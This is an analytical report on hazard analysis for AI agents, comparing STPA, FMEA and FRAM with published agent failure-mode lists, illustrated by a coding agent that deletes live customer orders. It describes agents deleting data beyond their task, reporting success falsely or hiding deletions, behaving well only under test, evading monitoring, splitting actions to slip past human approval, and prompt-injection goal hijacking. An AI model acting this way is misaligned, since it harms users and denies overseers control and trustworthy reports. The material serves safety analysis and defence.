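| Not given | The agent finishes without deleting a temporary copy of customers' names and addresses, which every employee can read | People without permission can read customers' details |
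| Mistimed | The agent deletes the old orders before the website has switched to the new table | Customers' orders vanish from their accounts |
| Wrong duration | The agent deletes the old orders in batches and stops halfway | Some orders exist twice, and the warehouse ships them twice |

The company's ban on deleting customer records would lead an analyst to the hazard of premature deletion, but not to the hazard of failing to delete the temporary copy. An analyst who also read the GDPR could find the second hazard, because the regulation limits how long companies may keep personal data.

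In step 4, the analyst looks for causes. If the agent deletes the old orders while the new table is incomplete, the reason could lie in any of four places:

- The model's decision. The agent has seen that the two tables don't match, but its training rewarded finished tasks, so it deletes the orders anyway and reports success.
- The model's information. The agent compared the tables at one in the morning and deletes at three, and customers have placed orders in between.
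- The feedback. The copying tool returns the number of orders it tried to copy, and the agent takes this for the number it copied.
- The reviewer. The engineer could stop the agent but is asleep, and in the morning reads a summary that the agent wrote.

A perfectly aligned model could lose the orders because of the old comparison or the tool's message. The tool isn't broken either, if it is documented as counting attempts.

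A command can also go wrong after a sound decision. The agent might correctly decide to delete a temporary table, but the tool might send the command to the wrong server, or the database might automatically delete every order linked to that table. An analyst who looked only at the agent's choices would miss both failures.

The causes need different remedies. A separate program that compares the tables immediately before the deletion would address the out-of-date comparison and the misleading message. It wouldn't stop a model that ignores the result unless it could also block the command.

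### Factors leading to loss of control

The model's own decision is the hardest cause to specify, because the control structure shows where a bad decision would matter but not which bad decisions a language model is prone to make. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) offers analysts a set of prompts for identifying them. (STAMP is the theory of accidents behind STPA.) The paper examines each part of a simple loop in which people control a process that contains an AI system, and describes 16 ways in which they could lose control.

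| Part of the loop | Scenarios | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| How people decide what to do | 5 | Safety rules are missing or out of date; people depend on the AI too much to switch it off; the AI acts faster than people can decide |
| What people believe about the AI | 6 | They don't know that it learned a different goal from the intended one, or that it behaves well only during tests |
| The process that contains the AI | 4 | The AI obeys commands only when they don't interfere with its own goals |
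| The channels for commands and feedback | 1 | The AI manipulates the login system so that the real controller appears to be an impostor |

The analysis treats deception as a false belief held by the people in charge. This is practical because it leads the analyst to ask what evidence would correct the belief. For example, after fifty uneventful nights, the retailer's engineer may believe that the agent respects the ban on deleting customer records. If the engineer's only evidence is fifty summaries written by the agent, the belief has very little support.

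In another scenario, an AI disobeys a command because it has understood that the command would make the system unsafe. The engineer might be grateful, but has still lost the ability to direct the agent. An analyst who defined hazards only by bad outcomes would leave this scenario out.

Barrett and colleagues tried the prompts on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to look for bomb threats in chat messages. They found the framework straightforward to apply and many of its rows relevant. That is weak evidence, since they wrote the prompts themselves and didn't compare the result with another method.

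They say the work covers only one simple control structure, and only while the system is in operation, not during its design or training. It leaves out interactions between several AI agents, malicious people, and systems in which an AI acts as an automated controller. The overnight agent may already be too complicated for this analysis if the automated check that can block its commands is also an AI model.

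Barrett and colleagues also write that they do not attempt to address alignment. Their framework includes misaligned goals and deceptive behaviour, but they treat misalignment as a possible cause and follow its consequences round the loop. They don't explain how a model becomes misaligned or how anyone could detect it. The scenarios about hidden goals come from alignment research, and an analyst who had only the diagram would have been unlikely to think of them.

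### Three methods and a frontier laboratory

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) modelled a larger system, a generic leading AI company that uses coding agents on its own software. They based this company on public documents and assumed that it had safeguards such as restricted environments, monitoring and human code review. They then asked how people could lose the ability to constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm.

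The team rejected FMEA because it is less suited to hazards that arise from interactions between parts. They also rejected fault trees, partly because a gradual loss of control may have no identifiable trigger. They used three other methods.

Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) checks the plan of a system for gaps before anyone builds it. AI companies don't publish such a plan, so Carlucci and colleagues assembled one from safety frameworks, risk reports and California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI. They found about 50 points where it was incomplete or inconsistent. Four control actions had no named owner, including pausing or restricting a model and reporting incidents to the regulator. One role could approve temporary use of a model before its audit was complete, but no one was assigned to withdraw it. The companies may have assigned people to these jobs without saying so publicly.

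STECA uses some of the same documents as a duty-derived list, but the analyst asks who will carry out each duty and how they will know whether it worked.

For STPA, the team modeled three controllers: a safety team, a software engineer and the agent. They defined six losses and eight hazards, and found 22 unsafe versions of seven control actions. A language model then helped generate about 250 scenarios, which another instance of the model grouped into 35 general types.

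In one unsafe action, the safety team shuts down an agent too late, after it has produced something harmful. The alarm may have arrived late, or the team may have waited for approval. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports that OpenAI reviews its internal coding agents' sessions about 30 minutes after they end. An agent like the retailer's could run dozens of commands in that time. Other scenarios include a shutdown that needs the agent's cooperation, and background programs that keep running after the agent has stopped.

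The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is for hazards that build up through ordinary work while every control operates as designed. Carlucci and colleagues found four patterns:

- Staff grant exceptions to permissions, drop alerts that never caught anything and review more code in the same time. Each change is sensible, but all the safeguards weaken together.
- The company switches to a new model overnight, and the monitoring remains tuned to the old one.
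- Code and tests written by the agent accumulate until they become the standard for judging its later work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, and check whether the two agree instead of whether the code is right.

The retailer's engineer could fall into the last pattern even when they aren't rushed. The pattern would be hard to find with FMEA, because no part fails, or with STPA, because no single command needs to be unsafe. FRAM is the best method for finding this kind of slow decay, but it assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions. That makes it a poor choice for finding deliberate deception, such as an agent adapting its behaviour to evade monitoring.

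All these hazards are hypotheses. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data, so they couldn't check whether any of the hazards occurs, and they declined to rank them by likelihood or severity. FRAM in particular is designed for observing how people actually work, but public documents describe how they are supposed to work.

The team also expects other analysts to produce different lists from the same sources. The table of unsafe control actions seems to support this. It has no entry for wrong duration under any of the seven actions. Its only two entries for "execute shell commands" are commands that exceed the task and necessary commands that the agent doesn't run. An analyst who copied those entries for the retailer would miss the mistimed deletion and the deletion that stops halfway. The team covers interrupted operations elsewhere, but as a result of someone shutting the agent down.

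### How many hazards each method finds

Few studies have run different methods on the same system and counted the results. Sulaman and colleagues did so with a car's collision avoidance system, which warns the driver and then brakes. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22, and together they found 30 distinct ones. The overlap was only partial. Eight of the FMEA hazards had no counterpart in the STPA results, and 11 of the STPA hazards had none in the FMEA results. (The paper's diagram gives the second figure as nine, but its detailed comparison shows 11, because two STPA hazards each match two from FMEA.)

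On this evidence, neither method can replace the other. STPA described causes in more detail, especially for delayed or missing signals, but FMEA found software errors too. Neither method found any hazards caused by human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest this is because the system involves little human input. That would not be true of an agent whose main safeguard is a person reading its work.

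In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), three groups of seven students analysed the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. Each group used a different method on each system. The students recorded safety requirements, which state what the software must do to avoid a hazard.

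| Method | Share of requirements | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23.1% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA had the best results, but its lead is smaller than the table suggests. The shares of requirements add up to 100%, so they appear to be shares of everything the students wrote down, not of a complete list. STPA also took the longest, and per minute it produced only about 10% more than FMEA. Each average is based on three group reports by students with little experience of safety analysis.

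Other comparisons favour STPA more strongly. Slides by Kim describe a trial at Japan's space agency in which STPA found everything that a fault tree analysis found, as well as design flaws, software errors and hazardous interactions. *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes* (Fleming, Thomas and Leveson, 2015) argues that the aviation industry's usual process is too limited for complex modern aircraft. Leveson developed STPA, so independent comparisons deserve more weight. Companies can also use more than one method. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) lists FMEA, fault trees and STPA among the techniques for self-driving cars, and describes STPA as important for complex systems.

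None of these studies concerns a language model or an agent. Brakes and train doors have few enough commands that an analyst can go through all of them. An agent with a command line can do almost anything a programmer can, so the analyst has to group its actions under headings such as "delete records", and may choose headings that hide a hazard.

### The limits of the diagram

The main weakness of a hazard list derived from failure mechanisms is that it can be only as complete as the model of the system and the analyst's idea of what can go wrong. A hazard that begins outside the model won't appear on the list, however carefully the analyst examines what the model includes.

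*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) gives some evidence that the control structure diagram affects which hazards the analysis finds. It presents DeepSTPA, which adds the development process and more detail about the machine-learning component to the diagram. With more control actions to examine, the analysis found hazards that ordinary STPA had missed, but took longer.

The overnight agent's control structure starts when the engineer assigns the task, so it doesn't include training. Yet one of the causes listed in the example was that training had rewarded finished tasks. That cause came from general knowledge of how developers train language models, and an analyst without this knowledge could have followed all four steps correctly and missed it. Adding the training process to the diagram would make the analyst more likely to find it, but the analyst would still need to know that a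 model can learn to pursue the reward over the purpose of the task.

Hazard analyses can also overlook the analyst's own tools. According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), people who use language models for hazard analysis always study the aircraft or the infusion pump and never the software that is helping them. The paper applies STPA to this software and finds hazards such as a doctored system description that steers the analysis, or a report released with unresolved errors. These hazards are relevant to any hazard list for AI agents that a language model helped to write. That includes the scenarios from Carlucci and colleagues, who warn that such help can skew which scenarios an analyst considers. A model might also overlook the same things as the agent under study.

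### Nuclear power, 1975 to 2011

Nuclear engineers have assessed the same reactors with hazard lists drawn from regulations and with lists drawn from causal analysis. In the early 1970s, American regulators judged a reactor's safety largely by whether it could withstand a set of "design basis accidents", such as the sudden break of a large cooling pipe. They reasoned that a plant that could survive the worst credible accident could also survive smaller ones.

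The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), known as WASH-1400, estimated how equipment failures and human errors could combine to damage a reactor. It used fault trees and event trees. An event tree follows an initial event forward through the success or failure of each safeguard. The study found that small leaks and routine disturbances contributed more to the risk than large pipe breaks did.

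After a 1978 review criticized the study's numbers and the way it presented them, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and agreed that the study's peer review had been inadequate.

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania opened as it should but failed to close, causing a small leak of cooling water. The President's Commission on the accident, known as the Kemeny Commission, found that a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the valve was shut, misread the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling, and the core partly melted.

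An FMEA could have listed the stuck valve. The larger problem was that the feedback showed a command instead of its result, as it did in the overnight agent's copying tool. An analyst would be more likely to find this flaw by asking what the operators would believe.

The regulations had not prepared the operators for this. Time's *Energy*, a 1979 article on the commission's report, says that their training met the NRC's standards, which the commission called "shallow". The NRC had considered requiring more instruments for diagnosing accidents as early as 1975, but according to the President's Commission, industry opposition delayed them. The industry argued, among other things, that the instruments would cover accidents beyond those that regulations required plants to withstand, and so used the prescribed list as a reason not to prepare for others. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), a review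 by Congress's auditors, says the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but, given its approach to licensing, had not considered most of them important.

The Three Mile Island accident restored the reputation of WASH-1400, the Reactor Safety Study. The American Nuclear Society's history, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, credits the study with identifying key weaknesses that led to the accident. This was a success for causal analysis, but the study didn't prevent the accident, and its methods could still miss a hazard when analysts drew the system's boundary too narrowly.

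Risk studies of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had concentrated on failures that begin inside the plant. Its defences were designed for a tsunami of about 6 metres. In 2008, engineers at its owner, TEPCO, calculated that one of more than 15 metres was possible, but the company asked for further study instead of building higher defences. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the plant, and a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the buildings that held most of its emergency generators and electrical equipment. Three reactors melted down.

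The flood also invalidated the reliability calculation for backup systems, which assumes that they fail independently. If each of two generators fails once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in 10,000. That figure doesn't apply when one wave can reach both generators. The retailer would make the same mistake if it counted the nightly backup as an independent safeguard when the agent's credentials also allowed the agent to delete that backup.

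## Lists of failure modes made for AI agents and misaligned models

A company that deploys an AI agent may prefer to start from a published list of the ways agents fail instead of running its own FMEA or STPA. Several organisations have produced such lists since 2025. Their entries come from reasoning about how training shapes a model's goals, attacking agents to see which attacks succeed, and sorting reports of past failures.

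Anyone who uses a published list also takes on its makers' view of where trouble comes from. People who attack systems for a living will write a lot about attackers. For the retailer's overnight coding agent, it matters whether the list covers live orders that disappear without an attacker.

### Reward hacking, goal misgeneralisation and deception

Developers train a model partly by scoring its behaviour and making high-scoring behaviour more likely, but the score only approximates what they want. Reward hacking is specification gaming in which the model raises this score in a way that defeats the developers' purpose, for example by deleting records to make searches faster.

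*Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as a formula. With R* as the true reward and R̂ as the proxy that the developer specifies, the risk is said to arise when max E[R̂] ≠ max E[R*], meaning that the highest expected scores on the two measures differ. This condition isn't quite right, because doubling every proxy score would make the two maximums differ even if the same behaviour were still best on both measures. The risk depends on how the behaviour that maximises R̂ scores on R*. If careful work earns 8 on both measures, and deleting the records earns 10 on the proxy and −50 on the true reward, training will favour deletion.

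Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the score is right. Two different goals may lead to the same behaviour throughout training and so earn the same score, and the model may learn the wrong one. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with a video game in which the coin always lay at the far right of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end, still jumping over obstacles competently. A coding agent trained only on disposable copies of databases could have a similar problem. Deleting records there was harmless, so nothing in training separated "finish the task" from "finish the task without losing anything people need".

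A model is deceptive when it leads people to believe something false about what it has done or will do because this helps it get a reward or reach a goal. Deception can result from reward hacking. If graders see only an agent's summary of its work, training rewards summaries that look good, including those that omit that the agent deleted something. Deception could also result from goal misgeneralisation, since a model with an unintended goal might behave well in tests to avoid retraining.

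All three entries come from a causal model of training, a stage that the control diagram for the overnight agent left out. Each calls for a different test. For reward hacking, a tester can search for ways to satisfy the scoring rule without doing the intended task. Goal misgeneralisation shows up when the tester changes something that stayed constant in training. For deception, the tester needs a record that the agent can't edit, to compare with the agent's account. But this kind of reasoning can't show how often these failures happen, and an imaginative analyst can keep adding entries indefinitely.

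### Microsoft's list

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, published a list of 27 failure modes in April 2025. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, describes the method as an FMEA of current and expected future agents. The team started from five abilities that most agents have: acting autonomously, observing their environment, changing it, remembering, and working with other agents. They tested existing systems, reviewed code, and interviewed developers outside the company. Teams across Microsoft then vetted the results, according to the company's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025).

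Each entry has a description and a sample scenario, but not the risk scores that an FMEA normally includes. The list is divided two ways:

| | Security | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| New with agents | 6 entries, such as agent impersonation | 4 entries, such as loss of an organisation's knowledge |
| Already seen in other AI systems | 10 entries, such as memory poisoning | 7 entries, such as hallucinations |

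Bryan and colleagues treat misalignment as an effect that a failure mode can have, not as one of the 27 failure modes. They list it as an effect of all six new security failure modes, in which an attacker takes over, adds or misdirects an agent. They don't list it for "prioritization leading to user safety issues", the failure mode closest to misalignment without an attacker. In one of its sample scenarios, an agent that has to keep adding entries to a database finds that storage is running out and deletes all the existing entries to make room.

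The 2025 list covers almost exactly what the retailer should worry about here, but a tester who searched it for misalignment would find descriptions of attacks.

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) describes the 2025 list as "largely forward-looking" and adds seven entries based on a year of attacks on deployed agents. All seven concern attackers or information that helps them. In goal hijacking, for example, an attacker redirects the agent with instructions that look like part of its task. In session context contamination, an attacker plants data early in a long session to influence later steps.

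The testers succeeded most consistently at getting around human approval. They either wore the approver down with requests or split a harmful action into steps that each looked too minor to review. An agent that took the same small steps without an attacker would probably get past the reviewer too, so the finding is useful beyond security. But red teamers play the attacker, so they can't learn what an agent does when nobody interferes with it. The update is based on better evidence than the original list, but it makes the list focus even more on attacks.

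### OWASP's ten risks

OWASP, a non-profit best known for its list of common security flaws in web applications, published a list for agents in December 2025. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 experts. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, describe thousands of comments and a review board with members from NIST, Microsoft, Amazon and elsewhere. The table uses the short definitions from *Agentic Security*, a set of slides by Sotiropoulos (2026), one of the project's leaders.

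| Entry | What goes wrong | Where the trouble starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Planted text changes what the agent is trying to do | Attacker |
| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses legitimate tools to do harm | Mostly an attacker |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | The agent gains authority that nobody meant it to have | Weak permissions, which an attacker exploits |
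| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A tool or other outside component carries harmful instructions | Attacker |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | Attacker |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | False information steers later decisions | Attacker |
| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges, alters or replays messages between agents | Attacker |
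| 8. Cascading failures | One error spreads through connected agents | Fault or attacker |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | People approve harmful actions because they trust the agent too much | Attacker |
| 10. Rogue agents | The agent departs from its intended purpose | Attack or gradual drift |

Misalignment appears mainly in the tenth entry, which Sotiropoulos and colleagues associate with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". The slides put more weight on compromise, and list repeated injections, behavioural drift and compromised components as routes to it. *OWASP ASI10*, a glossary page from the security vendor PointGuard AI, also places reward hacking and scheming in this entry. A tester would have to split the category before using it, because it covers agents that an attacker has taken over, agents that game their metrics and agents that hide their aims.

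The list's ten entries reflect the informed opinion of the experts who chose them. The launch announcement gives an example for six of the entries, and these examples vary in kind. One, EchoLeak, was a demonstration by researchers that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data.

Agreement between OWASP's list and others is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the lists may have taken a shared entry from a single source. Two leaders of Microsoft's red team sat on OWASP's review board, Microsoft's 2025 list refers to an earlier OWASP document, and Kumar, Birur and colleagues took inspiration from OWASP for their seven risk domains.

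### Building entries from combinations

Two other lists come closer to a causal derivation, because their makers combined the parts of an agent, or the stages of a failure, systematically. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, introduce the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, which two of them developed at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. An analyst using it works through three questions:

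1. Which element of the system is involved? There are 20, comprising four components such as the model and its memory, three aspects of design such as access controls, and 13 capabilities such as running code.
2. How does it fail? The agent itself may fail, someone may manipulate it from outside, or a tool or resource may malfunction.
3. What can result? The framework has four security categories and five safety categories.

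The first two questions alone give 60 combinations. Khoo and colleagues warn that some make no sense, such as a "tool malfunction" of the instructions, and suggest keeping only risks that research or a case study supports. Their own draft register has 46. (They also write that 48 of its risks apply to one of their example systems, so the text and the register don't quite match.)

The list can be adapted to an agent's capabilities. An agent that can only search the web doesn't need the entries for payments or deleting files. For a hypothetical research assistant, Khoo and colleagues start with 38 applicable risks, score each for impact and likelihood, and keep ten. They drop "insufficient alignment of LLM behaviour" because the task is narrow and a person checks the output. Dropping it is sensible there but would be a mistake for the overnight agent, whose changes go live before anyone checks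 them.

The register covers misaligned behaviour in several entries. Besides a general entry on alignment, it lists plans that overlook safety, unrequested deletion of data, and an agent that delegates tasks to avoid controls. An analyst who starts from the file-handling capability will identify the deletion of live orders as a hazard without having to explain why a model might do it. The suggested controls include human approval for destructive changes.

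*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, presents models that read the full record of an agent's run and diagnose what went wrong. Its taxonomy has three dimensions: eight risk sources, eleven failure modes and ten kinds of real-world harm. The paper criticises lists that put prompt injection and unauthorised access in the same set of categories, because prompt injection is a source of risk and unauthorised access is a result. With separate dimensions, a diagnosis can include both.

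The eight sources follow the agent's working loop: the user's request, what the agent observes, what its tools return, and its own reasoning. This is a simple causal model, and it barely covers misalignment. Six of the sources involve a malicious user, hidden instructions or a compromised tool. Another is unreliable information. The last, "inherent agent or LLM failures", groups misalignment with hallucinations, flawed reasoning and choosing the wrong tool.

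The deleted orders show the difference this makes, because not all of the lists distinguish between a mistake, prompt injection and misalignment. The placements below are judgement calls.

| List | Deletion by mistake | Deletion after prompt injection | Deletion by a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2025 | Misinterpretation of instructions | Cross-domain prompt injection | Prioritization leading to user safety issues |
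| OWASP | Tool misuse, loosely | Agent goal hijack | Rogue agents |
| Agentic Risk and Capability Framework | Insufficient capability and reliability | Prompt injection via malicious files | Insufficient alignment |
| AgentDoG | Inherent agent or LLM failures | Indirect prompt injection | Inherent agent or LLM failures |

Every list classifies prompt injection precisely. AgentDoG's failure modes could record that an agent acted without confirmation, but its source categories would not distinguish a confused agent from one that knowingly took a forbidden shortcut.

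### Coding observed failures

Another way to build a list is to collect failures, label each one, and derive the categories from the cases. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cemri and colleagues (2025) did this for multi-agent systems and grouped the failures they observed into faults in system design, misalignment between agents, and gaps in checking the work.

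Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected public reports from 2022 to 2026. Their team overlaps with the one behind the red-teaming paper. They found 602 candidates in 17 kinds of source, merged the duplicates and kept 487 records, each with a link and a supporting quotation. The labels separate harm that someone suffered from harm that researchers only showed to be possible:

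| How the event came to light | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosed to the vendor or public | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Failures without an adversary make up 19% of all the records but 47% of those with actual harm. Vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations dominate the collection, and almost none of them hurt anyone. Counting published cases therefore makes attacks look like a larger share of the problem than the records of harm suggest. Testing has a similar bias. The registry compares its records with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents, and reports that an attacker triggers every test.

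The 47% can't be generalized to all agent failures, because nobody knows how many go unreported and the registry includes some physical autonomous systems as well as language models. It also isn't a rate of misalignment, because "no adversary" includes plain mistakes. One person assigned or settled the labels, and a second person could see those labels when checking them, so there is no independent measure of how consistently people would apply the categories.

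Coding also can't add a failure to the list until it has happened and someone has noticed it. This is a particular problem when the failure is deception, because no one reports a deception that succeeds.

### Several agents together

When a company divides work among several agents, some failures arise between them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts these failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, agents with a common goal get in each other's way. One of the retailer's agents might copy orders to a new table while another is still adding orders to the old one. In conflict, the agents want different things, as when two departments' agents compete for the same server and neither finishes. In collusion, agents cooperate when people don't want them to. For example, pricing agents at rival shops might work together to keep prices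 high.

This list comes from reasoning about incentives, and the failures on it can occur even when no single agent is faulty or under attack. An experiment can add a more specific entry. Srinivasan and colleagues tried to learn why a team of agents can make less safe choices than one agent running the same model, as earlier work had found.

In their main task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 patient records to work from, and the researchers tested the program on another 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 a patient and discharge $500. The instructions asked the agents to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000. The agents had to choose between safety and cost, because no program could meet both targets. Catching 95% of cases meant treating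 at least 27 patients, and treating 27 and discharging the rest would cost an average of $1,445.

The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers who couldn't message each other. They ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the sepsis detection rate of the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

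A language model then read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview agents did each of these less often than the single agent. Some team members noticed the harm but ignored it, explained it away, or treated it as someone else's job. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who fail to help in an emergency when others are present.

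To see how much testing, noticing and fixing explained each arrangement's advantage over the ordinary team, they estimated the advantage before and after accounting for those behaviours. The advantage should shrink if the behaviours were the reason for it.

| Arrangement | Advantage over the ordinary team | Advantage after accounting for the three behaviours | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 3.9 points | 84% |
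| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points | 3.2 points | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 6.4 points | 76% |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 points | 14.4 points | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 31.8 points | 12.0 points | 62% |

The safety lead was one programmer with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change any file. This arrangement is stronger evidence than the regression because the researchers changed who was responsible and the results improved. The specification seems instead to have made each agent more cautious about its own part. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems.

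The explanation is less well supported outside this task. When the agents built a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. The three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7. The study covers no models from other developers. The model that labelled the sepsis transcripts also had each run's final result, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. The safety score counts only missed cases, so a program that treated everybody would get a perfect score.

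Still, the result is a much more useful entry than "multi-agent failure". It specifies a condition (divided work), a behaviour (nobody tests or repairs the combined result) and a control (one agent responsible for the whole). Suppose the retailer has one agent copy the orders, a second delete the old table and a third switch the website over. All three could follow their instructions correctly while nobody checks that the copy is complete. The nearest entry in the Singapore register covers an agent that delegates to obscure responsibility deliberately, but here nobody intends that. Miscoordination is closer, but too broad to suggest this test.

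### Are misalignment entries speculative?

NIST excluded "speculative risks" from its list of twelve risks, and Khoo and colleagues advise keeping only risks supported by research or case studies. Their concern about speculative entries is reasonable, because every entry takes up testers' time and the list of things a model might conceivably do is endless.

Real incidents that list makers cite as examples of misalignment may also have more ordinary explanations. OWASP's example of a rogue agent is a coding agent on the Replit platform that deleted a live database in 2025. In his slides, Sotiropoulos attributes the deletion to a maintenance task that the agent hallucinated, which sounds like a mistake. He also quotes Replit's chief executive as saying that the agent "hid it and lied about it", but a false report could come from the same confusion. Khoo and colleagues cite the incident only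 as evidence that agents can delete data, which it clearly supports.

The main reply is that researchers can observe many of these behaviours in tests without waiting for an accident. Langosco's game agent is a clear case of goal misgeneralisation. The agents in EU-Agent-Bench often chose unlawful actions during harmless tasks, and the teams in the sepsis experiment left known dangers in place. No attacker told either group to do so. Leaving harmful choices during ordinary work off a list would now mean ignoring this evidence.

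Evidence for deliberate deception needs more careful handling. Kumar, Birur and colleagues report risk scores of up to 85% in a category that includes manipulation and deception. But their test scenarios were attacks, and they replaced any that failed to draw a concerning response from a baseline agent. The score is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent deceives people unprompted. The paper also cites Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Safety training failed to remove the behaviour. This shows that safety training can leave deception in place, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces deception, because the researchers trained the models to behave this way on purpose.

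Yet the models best at deceiving people would leave the least evidence, because a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. That seems a good enough reason to keep deception on the list while its frequency is unknown, rather than wait for stronger evidence.

List makers can make such an entry less speculative by describing behaviour instead of motive. For example, they could replace "The agent has hidden goals", which is hard to test, with "The agent's summary omits a destructive command that appears in the log". The retailer could count these omissions every morning, whether they were mistakes or strategy.

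## Laws and codes that name failure mechanisms

Some legal duties require a company to work out how its own system could fail. To derive hazards from one of these duties, an analyst still has to do a hazard analysis such as FMEA or STPA. Since 2025, a few legal texts have also named failure mechanisms, including deception and resistance to being changed. Analysts can now take several hazard list entries from legal texts that used to come only from alignment research.

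### Article 9 of the AI Act

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage the system's risks for as long as it is in use. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must also take into account what it learns from monitoring the system after release, and take measures against the risks it finds.

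Deriving hazards from duties produces almost nothing for Article 9, which requires the provider to make a hazard list but doesn't name any hazards itself. The only danger behind it is that the provider hasn't thought about what could go wrong, which is a failing of the company rather than something the overnight coding agent might do. The cybersecurity clause of Article 15, by contrast, addresses a specific danger, an attacker who steers the system.

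The Act doesn't prescribe the engineering method a provider needs to carry out the instruction. An FMEA, an STPA or a published list of failure modes could all serve. Whether a risk is "reasonably foreseeable" probably also depends on what others have published. Microsoft's 2025 list describes an agent that deletes database entries to free up storage, so a company selling a database agent in 2028 would struggle to argue that this failure was unforeseeable.

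The Act's definition of foreseeable misuse also covers interaction with other systems, including other AI systems, while the ISO/IEC definition mentions only human behaviour. An analyst following Article 9 should therefore ask what happens when a supplier's agent sends the retailer's agent a bad instruction.

Another part of the article limits the search to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or technical information for its users. European standards bodies are drafting a standard to put the article into practice. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the draft requires providers to consider a system's autonomy and adaptiveness when they look for risks. This should lead providers to consider the failures of agents, but they still have to know what those failures are.

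### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems that companies build on them. It presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the developer of such a model must assess and reduce that risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to meet this duty. Independent experts wrote it, with several rounds of comments from companies and civil society.

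The European Commission says the Code's Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to a small number of companies. The chapter's chairs had about 5 to 15 in mind, according to their statement, which is reproduced with the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The underlying duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

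A developer who signs the Code must always assess four specified risks:

| Specified risk | What it covers | Who or what does the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | The model makes an attack or accident much easier or worse | Mostly people |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, change or stop the model | The model |
| Cyber offence | The model makes large, sophisticated attacks possible | Mostly people |
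| Harmful manipulation | The model helps distort the beliefs or behaviour of whole populations or powerful decision-makers | People or the model |

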